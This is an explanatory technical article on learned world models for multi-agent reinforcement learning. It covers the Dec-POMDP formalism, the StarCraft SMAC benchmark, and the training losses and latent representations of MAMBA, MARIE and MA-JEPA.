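# Learned World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

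## Background to learning policies in a learned simulator

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. It is trained on records of past interaction, which include the agents' observations and actions, the rewards that followed, and whether the episode continued. If its predictions are good enough, agents can practise in the model instead of the environment, using it as a simulator that nobody had to program by hand.

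In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time. Common examples are teams of drones, self-driving cars, and trains on a shared rail network. These agents need a lot of practice, and world models are one way to reduce how much of it must happen in the real environment.

Reinforcement learning itself is learning by trial and error. At each time step an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

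$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Some methods learn the value of each action (its expected return, written Q) and pick the action with the highest value. Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, and use the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

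### A team task, formally

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark (SMAC) based on small battles in the video game StarCraft II. One of its maps, 3s5z, pits three Stalkers (which shoot) and five Zealots (which fight at close quarters) against an identical army controlled by the game's scripted AI. A separate agent controls each of the eight friendly units.

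Each agent observes only a circle of radius 9 around its unit. It gets the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit inside the circle, plus the last actions of visible teammates and some terrain data. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack one of the eight enemies within a range of 6, so a unit has to move closer before it can attack an enemy outside that range. The team earns reward for damage, kills and winning. The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

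The standard formal model of such a task is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) defines in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as a tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$. In the skirmish, its parts are as follows.

- $I$ is the set of agents, here eight.
- $S$ is the set of true states: the position, health, shield and weapon cooldown of every unit on the map. The battle starts from a state drawn from an initial distribution.
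- $A_i$ is the set of actions of agent $i$. One action from each agent, taken together, makes the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $O_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ may observe, and $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ gives the probability of the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after the team's action has led to $s'$.
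- $H$ is the number of steps before the episode ends, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Both $T$ and $R$ take the joint action as input because the outcome of a step can depend on what every agent does. For example, whether an enemy Zealot survives the next step depends on how many of the eight units shoot at it.

A solution is a joint policy, with one policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ per agent, where $h_i$ is that agent's own history of actions and observations. The history matters because the current observation leaves much out. A Stalker that cannot see a teammate cannot tell whether the teammate is dead or just far away, but remembering where the teammate last stood would help. Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. In practice, how much memory helps varies by task. Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with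 and without recurrent memory and found that it was not required on 3s5z but was crucial on a map where three Stalkers must keep retreating from five Zealots while shooting at them.

### Why several learners make it harder

Partial observation alone makes the problem very large. In a toy task with two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories over three steps. A deterministic policy must fix an action for each history, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies, and two agents have 16,384 pairs of policies. With a fourth step, the number of pairs passes a billion. Solving a finite Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential, while the fully observed single-agent problem takes only polynomial time.

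The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But because the teammates are also learning, the environment seems to change from each agent's viewpoint, even though the game's rules stay the same. This problem is called non-stationarity. For example, suppose one Zealot learns that attacking the nearest Stalker works because two teammates usually join in. If the teammates then learn to prefer another target, the Zealot's attack fails in the same situation where it used to succeed.

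Amato formalizes the mechanism for independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns values only for its own actions. The value an agent learns for action $a_i$ after history $h_i$ is an average over what its teammates did during learning, weighted by the empirical frequency $\hat{P}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{h} \mid h_i, a_i)$ of each joint action and joint history. If the teammates' policies were fixed, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem and this estimate would be sound. But their policies are rarely fixed, so the average drifts as they change.

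Independent learning can still work well. Amato notes that policy-gradient versions, which adjust the policy directly to raise return, converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions if all agents learn at the same time from the same episodes. The conditions that guarantee convergence for Q-learning are still an open question.

Non-stationarity is particularly harmful when agents learn from stored experience. Many single-agent methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past interaction from which they learn repeatedly. Early work on deep independent Q-learning disabled the buffer because agents did worse with it. Amato attributes this to agents drawing different samples from their separate buffers, so that they no longer learn from the same events. Egorov and Shpilman (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stress that policies change, so experience collected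 under old ones soon stops being relevant. Both effects are plausible, but only the second bears directly on the case for world models.

One could avoid non-stationarity altogether by treating the team as a single agent that picks the joint action. The trouble is the number of joint actions. In SMAC each agent has four moves, a stop, a do-nothing action for dead units, and one attack per enemy. On 3s5z that makes 14 actions each, and eight agents then have 14^8, or about 1.5 billion, joint actions. The number of agents sits in the exponent, so team size matters far more than the length of each agent's menu:

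| SMAC map | Agents | Enemies | Actions per agent | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 64 | 70 | 4,900 |
| corridor | 6 | 24 | 30 | 729 million |
| 3s5z | 8 | 8 | 14 | 1.5 billion |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 30 | 36 | about 10^42 |

These are upper bounds, because a living unit may not choose the do-nothing action and most attacks are out of range at any given moment. The first restriction alone cuts 3s5z to 13^8 joint actions, about 816 million. SMAC gives each agent an action mask, which lists the legal actions at that step. Even so, no method can score every joint action one by one on the larger maps.

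### Centralized training with decentralized execution

Most research takes an intermediate approach called centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). During training, which usually happens in a simulator or a laboratory, the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, and even the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. In SMAC, for example, the software supplies a global state covering all units on the map, which the benchmark's rules permit in training but forbid in testing.

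*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea through the planning literature on Dec-POMDPs back to team decision theory in the 1950s. Amato calls the idea vague and says that, as far as he knows, it has never been formally defined. He interprets it broadly, as covering any information or coordination that agents use while learning but lack when acting. This includes even parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network and differ only in their inputs.

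Two CTDE methods are the usual baselines for world models. Both are model-free, meaning they learn from real interaction without a world model.

MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO, a popular actor-critic method that keeps each policy update small. MAPPO's critic receives global information, while each actor receives only its own agent's observations. The agents can still act without global information after training because, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the critic is needed only during training.

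QMIX learns a value for each agent's own actions and combines these through a mixing network into one value $Q_{tot}$ for the team. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the mixing network to non-negative weights, so that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

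In QMIX, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, $Q_{tot}$, so if every agent picks its own best action, the result is also the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$. On 3s5z, which has 8 agents with 14 actions each, the team finds this joint action by checking 8 × 14 = 112 values, while a direct search would check 1.5 billion. The same constraint prevents QMIX from representing tasks where one agent's action can be good or bad depending on what another agent does.

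Giving a critic more central information does not necessarily improve performance. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared MAPPO with a variant whose critic gets only local observations, and the two performed very similarly on SMAC. Amato adds that under partial observation, critics based on the true state alone are unsound and can hurt performance.

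### StarCraft as a test bed

SMAC appears in nearly every comparison between world models and model-free methods. The 2019 paper lists 14 maps, but older maps remain available in the code, which is why Egorov and Shpilman count 23. Map names describe the armies. For example, 3s_vs_5z has three Stalkers against five Zealots, and 27m_vs_30m has 27 Marines against 30. Some maps are symmetric, others give the enemy more units, and a few require a specific trick. On corridor, six Zealots must block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded by 24 Zerglings. Samvelyan and colleagues also disabled the friendly units' automatic response to attacks, so agents must learn to fight back.

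"The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" sorts its maps into easy, hard and super hard by how well the algorithms of 2019 performed on them. Its protocol pauses training every 10,000 steps to play 32 test battles without exploration. The main measure is the share of battles won, plotted against the number of steps taken in the environment. This plot suits world models because their main claimed advantage is that they need fewer steps.

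SMAC has a known weakness that affects the map described above. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the agent's identity and the time step. Such a policy can only play back a memorized sequence of actions. On several maps, including 3s5z, MAPPO did as well with these limited inputs as with its normal ones. The original maps always begin with the same units in the same places, and they have too little randomness for the agents to need their observations. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent has information that matters for another agent's choice and that the other neither has nor can infer. They argue that this is rare in SMAC because agents have wide fields of view.

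SMACv2, the second version of SMAC, draws team compositions and starting positions at random for each episode. It also adds an option under which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it when it is in range. The random starts probably make the task harder for both the policy and the world model, since a battle that always opens the same way is easier to learn and easier to predict.

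### The three-step loop

Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO and QMIX on SMAC until they converged or had taken 10 million steps, and some of their football tasks ran to 50 million. World-model methods try to get by on much less. They repeat three steps:

1. The agents act in the real environment with their current policies, and the algorithm stores what happens: observations, joint actions, rewards, episode endings.
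2. The algorithm fits the world model to the stored data, so that from past observations and actions it predicts the next observations (or a compact internal code for them, the latent state), the rewards and whether the episode continues.
3. The algorithm picks recorded moments as starting points and lets the model predict onwards while the current policies choose the actions. It then improves the policies on these imagined rollouts, and the loop returns to the first step with better policies.

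"Real" here only means the actual task. In SMAC the real environment is a computer game.

The number of steps in an imagined rollout is its horizon. Egorov and Shpilman use a horizon of 15 in their system MAMBA. At that horizon, 10,000 recorded moments, each used once as a starting point, yield 150,000 predicted steps, and the same moments can be used again later with different actions. The loop saves interaction mainly because, as Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt write in *MA-JEPA* (2026), methods of this kind can reuse each real transition for many learning updates. MAPPO keeps no replay buffer, so it has to return to the environment for fresh data. QMIX keeps a buffer of the last 5,000 episodes in the SMAC experiments, but these recordings contain only the outcomes of actions the team actually took, whereas a world model can also estimate the outcomes of other actions.

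Egorov and Shpilman allowed between 100,000 and 500,000 steps per SMAC map, depending on difficulty, and Kaplowitz and colleagues allowed between 100,000 and 400,000.

The loop also keeps old experience useful after the policies change. Suppose the buffer holds a transition in which three Stalkers fired at one Zealot and it died. The teams' policies may have changed completely since then, but the transition is still valid, because $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ depends on the actions and not on why the agents chose them. The estimate of how good it was to fire does go out of date, because it depended on how the team would behave afterwards. A world model can still be trained on the old transition, and rolling it forward from the old state with the current policies gives a new estimate. Egorov and Shpilman give this as one of their reasons for using a world model.

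The argument holds only if the model takes the joint action as input and the recorded states resemble those the current team reaches. A model given only one agent's action averages over what the teammates did when the data was recorded, which reintroduces non-stationarity. A team that has just learned to win may also reach states that earlier versions of the team never did. The model's predictions are unreliable there, so the first step of the loop has to continue throughout training.

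Egorov and Shpilman acknowledge that MAMBA needs more computing time per collected trajectory than model-free methods, since it must also train the model and generate the rollouts. When the real environment is a game that runs on the same machine, using fewer environment steps may not reduce the total training time. Trading more computation for fewer steps looks better where real interaction is expensive, slow or unsafe, and Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, names robotics and autonomous driving as the standard cases. The approach also depends on the model being accurate, and the model's errors grow as it is fed its own outputs.

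### Where the loop comes from

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from the early 1990s, had all three parts of this loop long before the loop was applied to multiple agents. After each real step, a Dyna agent updated its value estimates from the result, recorded the transition in a simple model, and then made several more updates from transitions the model generated. In small tasks, the model could be a table.

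Tables do not work for images, so in *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used two neural networks. One compressed each video frame into a short code, and the other, a recurrent network, predicted the next code from the current one and the action. A very small controller then chose actions based on these codes. In one experiment, a game of dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely on the model's predictions and then transferred it to the actual game.

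Most multi-agent work follows a line of research that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began a year later with PlaNet (2019). PlaNet introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a latent model with a deterministic memory and a random component, and planned by searching inside the model for a good sequence of actions at every step. Dreamer (2020) replaced the search with an actor and a critic trained on imagined rollouts in the latent space, so choosing an action after training takes one pass through a network. DreamerV2 switched to discrete latent codes. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations.

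All of these systems have one agent. Egorov and Shpilman built MAMBA on DreamerV2 and describe it as the first method to extend world models to an arbitrary number of agents. Others have since built on newer designs in much the same way. Kaplowitz and colleagues observe that existing multi-agent methods have largely adapted single-agent architectures, adding components to handle the interactions between agents.

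## What the model is trained to predict

MAMBA's world model compresses what each agent observes into a latent state. It uses that state to predict the agent's observation, its reward, whether its episode continues and which actions are legal. The recorded battles contain the correct values for all four, so nobody has to label any data.

### One training step in MAMBA

After every StarCraft battle, MAMBA trains its model for 60 epochs on 20-step sequences from the replay buffer. The model is an RSSM. All agents share its weights, but each has its own latent state. Each step of a sequence goes as follows for agent $i$, a Stalker on 3s5z.

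1. A recurrent network updates the agent's memory: $h_t^i = f(h_{t-1}^i, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}, \mathbf{a}_{t-1})$. The bold letters stand for the latents and actions of the whole team, which an attention module combines.
2. The prior $p(z_t^i \mid h_t^i)$ gives probabilities for the random component $z_t^i$ from the memory alone.
3. The posterior $q(z_t^i \mid h_t^i, o_t^i)$ gives revised probabilities that also take the current observation into account. The model samples $z_t^i$ from these.
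4. Separate networks predict the observation $o_t^i$, the reward $r_t^i$ and the discount $\gamma_t^i$ from $h_t^i$ and $z_t^i$, which together make up the latent state.

Suppose three Stalkers have just fired at a Zealot. The memory reflects the shots, so the prior might put 70% of its probability on codes in which the Zealot is dead. The observation then shows that the Zealot survived, and the posterior moves nearly all the probability to codes in which it is alive.

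The model has to predict an observation it has just received. The observation reaches the predictor only through $z_t^i$, so a good reconstruction means that $z_t^i$ kept the information. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a single-agent world model without reconstruction, describes keeping this information in the latent state as the purpose of Dreamer's reconstruction loss.

An imagined rollout has no observations, so MAMBA skips the third step and samples $z_t^i$ from the prior, whose accuracy limits the accuracy of the rollout.

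### The loss for each prediction

Each predictor outputs a probability distribution. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that it gave to what actually happened. For example, giving the true outcome a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6. Egorov and Shpilman add up the losses over all agents and time steps and minimize them together:

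$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t,i} \Big[ -\ln p(o_t^i \mid h_t^i, z_t^i) - \ln p(r_t^i \mid h_t^i, z_t^i) - \ln p(\gamma_t^i \mid h_t^i, z_t^i) + \mathrm{KL}\big[ q(z_t^i \mid h_t^i, o_t^i) \,\|\, p(z_t^i \mid h_t^i) \big] \Big]$$

The first term is the observation loss. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which MAMBA builds on. DreamerV2's image predictor outputs the mean $\hat{o}$ of a normal distribution with variance 1, so the negative log-probability of an observation $o$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert o - \hat{o} \rVert^2$ plus a constant, and minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing squared error. MATWM, a later multi-agent system built on a transformer, uses the squared error directly (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025, *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

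The second term is the reward loss, which has problems of its own and gets a separate discussion below.

The third term trains the discount predictor, which accounts for both discounting and the end of the episode. DreamerV2 sets the predictor's target to the discount factor while the episode continues and to zero at the last step. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is lowest when the prediction equals the average target. With MAMBA's discount factor of 0.99 and a 20% chance that the episode ends now, the best prediction is 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79. In an imagined rollout, all later rewards are multiplied by this number, so they count for less when the episode is more likely to end before the agent can collect them.

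MAMBA is also trained to predict each agent's previous action from that agent's latent state, using the auxiliary loss $-\ln p(a_{t-1}^i \mid h_t^i, z_t^i)$. This encourages the latent state to depend mostly on the agent's own actions.

### The KL term

The last term in the sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prior is from the posterior. For one categorical variable it is

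$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

If the posterior puts all its probability on one class and the prior gives that class 90%, the divergence is about 0.1 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If the prior is instead uniform over 32 classes, the divergence is ln 32, or about 3.5 nats.

Training can reduce the divergence in two ways. It can move the prior towards the posterior, which improves the model's predictions, or move the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent easier to predict but may discard information from the latest observation. Early in training the prior is poor, so pulling the posterior towards it does harm.

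Hafner and colleagues dealt with this in DreamerV2 through KL balancing, which splits the term into two copies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)], \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats a value as a constant so that training does not adjust whatever produced it. The first copy trains only the prior, and the second trains only the posterior. The loss keeps the same value, but it now pulls the prior towards the posterior four times as strongly as it pulls the posterior towards the prior.

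KL balancing did better than the plain KL term on 44 of 55 Atari games and worse on 6. MAMBA uses the same weights, 0.8 and 0.2, but there is little evidence for them in multi-agent tasks. When Egorov and Shpilman switched KL balancing off on Flatland, a train-scheduling task, with five agents, overall performance hardly changed, while removing the auxiliary action loss reduced it a lot. That test covered only one environment and three random seeds, so it doesn't rule out that balancing helps in multi-agent tasks more generally.

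DreamerV3 added a floor to both copies, a technique called free bits. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, write the two losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{dyn} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{rep} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

with weights of 1 and 0.1. Below 1 nat the loss is constant and has no gradient, so training concentrates on the other losses. The floor guards against a degenerate solution in which $z$ is the same whatever the agent observes. Such a latent is perfectly predictable and contains no information.

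One nat is a strict threshold when it applies to the total across 32 variables. If the posterior puts all its probability on one class for each variable, the prior must assign those classes about 97% probability on average before the floor takes effect.

DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the prior and the posterior. With 32 classes, every class then has a probability of at least about 0.0003, which caps the divergence at roughly 8 nats per variable and prevents the sudden spikes seen in earlier experiments. In DreamerV3's ablations on 14 tasks, KL balancing and free bits did more than the other techniques to make training robust, though each technique was critical only on some of the tasks. MATWM and MA-JEPA both use the 1-nat floor, but the older MAMBA does not.

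### A code of 160 bits

MAMBA's $z_t^i$ consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. Written out, it is a string of 1,024 zeros and ones with 32 ones. Choosing one of 32 classes takes 5 bits, so the code can hold 32 × 5 = 160 bits.

The memory $h_t^i$ is a vector of continuous numbers and has no such limit. But an agent's observation can enter the memory only through $z$, so a single observation can add at most 160 bits. The message each agent sends its teammates about its latent state is also 160 bits.

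Sampling poses a problem for training. Neural networks learn by gradients, which say how a small change in each number would change the loss, and a random choice between classes has no gradient. DreamerV2 and MAMBA use the straight-through estimator. If $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $s$ the sampled vector with a single one, the model computes

$$z = s + p - \mathrm{sg}(p).$$

The two copies of $p$ cancel, so the value of $z$ is $s$. The gradient, however, flows through the first copy as if the model had passed on the probabilities instead of the sample. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the sample might be (0, 1, 0). If increasing the second entry would lower the loss, training raises the second probability. The estimate works well enough in practice, but it is biased because changing a probability actually changes how often the model picks that class, not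 how large its entry is.

Categorical latents did better than Gaussian ones, which use normal distributions, on 42 of the 55 Atari games and worse on 8. Hafner and colleagues say they do not know why, but they offer several hypotheses. The one that fits StarCraft best is that categorical latents are better at representing distinct outcomes, such as whether a Zealot under fire dies or survives. A categorical prior can put 70% on one outcome and 30% on the other, while a single normal distribution has one peak and puts much of its probability on values in between that match neither outcome.

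The prior predicts the 32 variables independently, given the memory. If one variable reflects whether the Zealot is alive and another its position, sampling them separately can produce a code that matches neither outcome. The KL term partly counters this because it also pushes the posterior towards codes that are easy to predict.

### Legal actions and dead agents

An imagined rollout has no game to supply the action mask, so Egorov and Shpilman added a classifier that predicts it from the latent state. With $m_k = 1$ for a legal action and 0 for an illegal one, its loss is the binary cross-entropy

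$$\mathcal{L}_{mask} = -\sum_k \big[ m_k \ln \hat{m}_k + (1 - m_k) \ln (1 - \hat{m}_k) \big].$$

On 3s5z the sum has 14 terms per agent, and on 2c_vs_64zg it has 70, most of them for attacks that are usually out of range. If 5 of the 70 actions were legal, a classifier that labeled every action illegal would be right 93% of the time but useless for choosing actions. MA-JEPA avoids this by averaging the loss over legal and illegal actions separately and weighting the two averages equally. Illegal actions matter because, as Deihim and colleagues point out, the model may predict an invalid state after one, which spoils the rest of the rollout.

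Agents also die at different times, which cannot happen in a single-agent game. Once a Zealot dies, MAMBA's training data places it in an absorbing state, an imaginary state that yields no reward and leads only back to itself. The environment supplies no meaningful observation for a dead unit, so MAMBA leaves out the observation loss there. The model learns to represent death only by predicting a reward of zero and a discount of zero. The absorbing state also lets the other agents' predictions reflect the Zealot's death.

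Because a discount of zero ends the Zealot's return at its death, a Zealot that dies while holding up the enemy gets no predicted reward for a later win. MA-JEPA, by Kaplowitz and colleagues, instead keeps predicting the shared reward for dead agents and ends the return only when the whole team is dead, so decisions made before an agent's death can still earn credit for the victory. A separate classifier predicts whether each agent is still alive. Once an agent's probability of being alive falls below 0.5, the model treats it as dead for the rest of the rollout.

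### Predicting rewards by classification

Rewards in SMAC vary a lot, since a step may earn nothing or be rewarded for dealing damage, killing an enemy or winning the battle. With squared error, the obvious loss, the gradient is proportional to the size of the mistake. If the model predicts zero, a reward of 100 produces a gradient a hundred times as large as a reward of 1 does. According to the DreamerV3 paper, large targets can make training with squared error diverge.

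Absolute error, which MAMBA uses for rewards, has a gradient of constant size. This makes it stable, but according to the same paper learning can stagnate. Absolute error is also minimized by predicting the median, so if one in three similar situations brings a bonus, the best prediction is no bonus.

Newer systems divide the range of rewards into buckets and treat the prediction as classification. The network gives each bucket a probability, and the predicted reward is the average of the bucket centers weighted by these probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for each of the network's raw outputs is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it stays between −1 and 1 however large the reward.

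The methods differ in how they turn a single number into target probabilities. MARIE, the system in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), uses HL-Gauss, which centers a normal distribution on the true reward and gives each bucket the share of the distribution that falls inside it. With the usual standard deviation of 0.75 bucket widths, a reward in the middle of a bucket gives that bucket a probability of about 50%, its two neighbors 23% each and the next two 2% each. Predicting a nearby bucket therefore gives a lower loss than predicting a distant one, unlike in ordinary classification.

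MATWM uses the symlog two-hot target from DreamerV3. The symlog function compresses large numbers of either sign and leaves small ones almost unchanged:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x) \ln(|x| + 1)$$

The symlog function turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9. DreamerV3 spaces its buckets evenly on this compressed scale, so they are narrow near zero and wider further out, and one set can cover rewards of any realistic size. The training target is called "two-hot" because it splits the probability between the two buckets nearest the reward. If those buckets lie at 1.7 and 6.4 and the reward is 5, the lower one gets about 30% and the upper one about 70%, which makes the weighted average 5.

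The evidence for classification comes mostly from single-agent work. In the DreamerV3 ablations, the two-hot target helped on average, though less than KL balancing and free bits. MARIE's results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that performance on the 3s_vs_5z map is very sensitive to the reward loss, and they used MAMBA's absolute error there instead of classification. MARIE had its largest lead over MAMBA on that map, with a median win rate of 88.6% against 10.5%, so classification cannot explain the lead.

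Even with a better reward loss, the latent state may not keep what matters for reward. *HarmonyDream* (2023), which studies how the losses inside a world model compete, reports that the reward loss in DreamerV3 is still much smaller than the observation loss, by two orders of magnitude on RLBench, a visually demanding set of robot tasks. The observation loss therefore largely determines what the latent state contains.

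### What reconstruction keeps and what it loses

The dominance of the image loss is not necessarily bad. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss gradients from shaping DreamerV2's latent states, performance fell on 51 of 55 Atari games and the average score dropped to nearly zero. Stopping the reward gradients made little difference overall and improved performance on 15 games. They suggest that features learned without regard to past rewards may carry over better to new situations.

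Reconstruction error measures how accurately the model reproduces the whole observation, including parts that don't matter for the task. DreamerV2 did poorly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel, so ignoring it barely increases the error. The same thing can happen in StarCraft, where agents receive lists of numbers instead of images. A small amount of remaining health can decide whether an enemy survives the next shot, but leaving it out adds very little to the squared error.

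MAMBA's KL term penalizes information in the latent state that the prior cannot predict, such as an enemy suddenly coming into view, even though the agent needs to know about it. The reconstruction loss favors keeping such information, so the weights of the two losses determine how much the latent state retains.

MARIE and MA-JEPA represent observations differently. The table shows how much each code can hold and which losses shape it.

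| System | Code for one observation | Capacity | Losses that shape the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMBA | 32 variables with 32 classes each | 160 bits | Observation, reward, discount, mask, action and KL |
| MARIE | 16 tokens from a codebook of 512 | 144 bits | Reconstruction and codebook losses |
| MA-JEPA | 32 variables with 64 classes each | 192 bits | Embedding, mask and KL, plus some gradients from outcome predictions |

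The systems have similar capacities, so they differ mainly in their losses. They also process sequences and train policies differently, so their win rates alone cannot show which representation is best.

### Observations as tokens

MARIE treats an observation somewhat like a short sentence. Its encoder turns the observation into 16 vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512 vectors. The 16 index numbers are the tokens, and a decoder turns them back into an observation. This kind of network is a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). With $E(o)$ for the encoder's output and $z_q$ for the codebook entries that replace it, the loss is

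$$\mathcal{L}_{VQ} = \lVert o - \hat{o} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[E(o)] - z_q \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_q] - E(o) \rVert^2, \qquad \beta = 10.$$

The first part of the loss is reconstruction error. The second moves the codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs, and the third keeps the outputs close to the entries. Picking the nearest entry has no gradient, so MARIE uses the straight-through estimator here as well.

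A codebook can collapse, meaning the encoder uses only a few of the entries. Zhang and colleagues ran into this when training from scratch, and addressed it by updating each entry as a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

A transformer then learns to predict the next observation's tokens one after another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{trans} = -\sum_{k=1}^{16} \ln p(x_{t+1,k} \mid \text{history}, x_{t+1,1}, \dots, x_{t+1,k-1})$$

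The model predicts each token from those before it, so it can avoid the mismatched combinations that MAMBA's independent variables allow. This makes prediction slower, since every imagined step takes 16 predictions in sequence for each agent. The loss needs no KL term because the tokenizer has already fixed the targets.

To test the tokenizer, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simpler scheme that sorts each number in the observation into one of 512 fixed-width bins. The bins keep more information, but an observation with 100 numbers becomes 100 tokens. The two schemes did about equally well only on 2s_vs_1sc, where an observation has close to 16 numbers anyway. On maps with longer observations, such as 3s_vs_4z, the bins did much worse. Both versions ran for the same amount of time, not the same number of environment steps, so part of the gap reflects the extra computation that longer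 sequences need. The comparison shows that compact tokens make better use of computing time, but it is weaker evidence about which scheme learns more from the same data.

MARIE's tokenizer is trained only to reconstruct observations. It receives no gradient from the reward or the transformer, so it gets no signal that a small amount of health matters more than a detail of the terrain. It also encodes each observation independently of earlier ones, whereas MAMBA's posterior can leave out what $h$ already contains. MARIE's agents act on reconstructed observations even in real battles, so that their inputs match those in imagined rollouts. The policy therefore also loses any information the tokenizer drops.

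### Embeddings without reconstruction

MA-JEPA, from September 2026, learns to predict embeddings. An encoder turns each observation into an embedding, a vector of learned features. The model has no decoder, and Kaplowitz and colleagues argue that the latent state therefore need not preserve details that are useful only for reconstruction.

The model still has a memory $h$, a categorical latent $z$, a prior and a posterior. Two small networks predict the embedding of the current observation, one from $h$ and $z$ together and one from $h$ alone:

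$$\mathcal{L}_{post} = d\big(P_{post}(h_t^i, z_t^i), \bar{e}_t^i\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{dyn} = d\big(P_{dyn}(h_t^i), \bar{e}_t^i\big)$$

Here $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The first loss trains the latent state to describe the current observation, and the second trains the memory to make that observation predictable. Both are multiplied by 2 in MA-JEPA's complete loss for an agent's local model. The complete loss also includes the mask loss, the two KL losses with the 1-nat floor (weighted 1 and 0.1, as in DreamerV3), and a term called SIGReg with a weight of 0.05.

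A model trained to predict embeddings can collapse, meaning that its encoder gives every observation the same embedding. Every prediction is then perfect, but the model has learned nothing. A decoder would prevent this, because different observations can't be reconstructed from identical embeddings. MA-JEPA has no decoder, so it needs other safeguards.

The target $\bar{e}$ comes from a second encoder, whose weights move only 1% of the way towards the main encoder's weights after each update. Gradients do not pass through this second encoder, so the model cannot lower its loss directly by making the targets simpler. As another safeguard, the SIGReg term projects a batch of embeddings onto 256 random directions and penalizes each projection for departing from a standard normal distribution. Identical embeddings would project to a single point in every direction and incur a large penalty.

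During training only, MA-JEPA uses a second model that takes in all agents' latent states and actions and predicts each agent's next embedding, along with rewards, continuation, masks and survival. The loss for the predicted embedding combines cosine similarity with the entry-by-entry difference from the encoder's actual output, because cosine similarity ignores the vector's length. Length matters because the posterior produces $z$ from the predicted embedding, instead of a real one, in MA-JEPA's rollouts. MA-JEPA uses the prior only to regularize training, whereas MAMBA uses it to generate every imagined latent.

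Further networks predict embeddings 2, 4 and 8 steps ahead from the agent's recorded actions. An extra loss trains these networks so that the prediction for the action taken matches the observed future better than predictions for other legal actions. This discourages predictions that don't depend on the action. However, Kaplowitz and colleagues note that the loss also favors different predictions for actions that have the same outcome.

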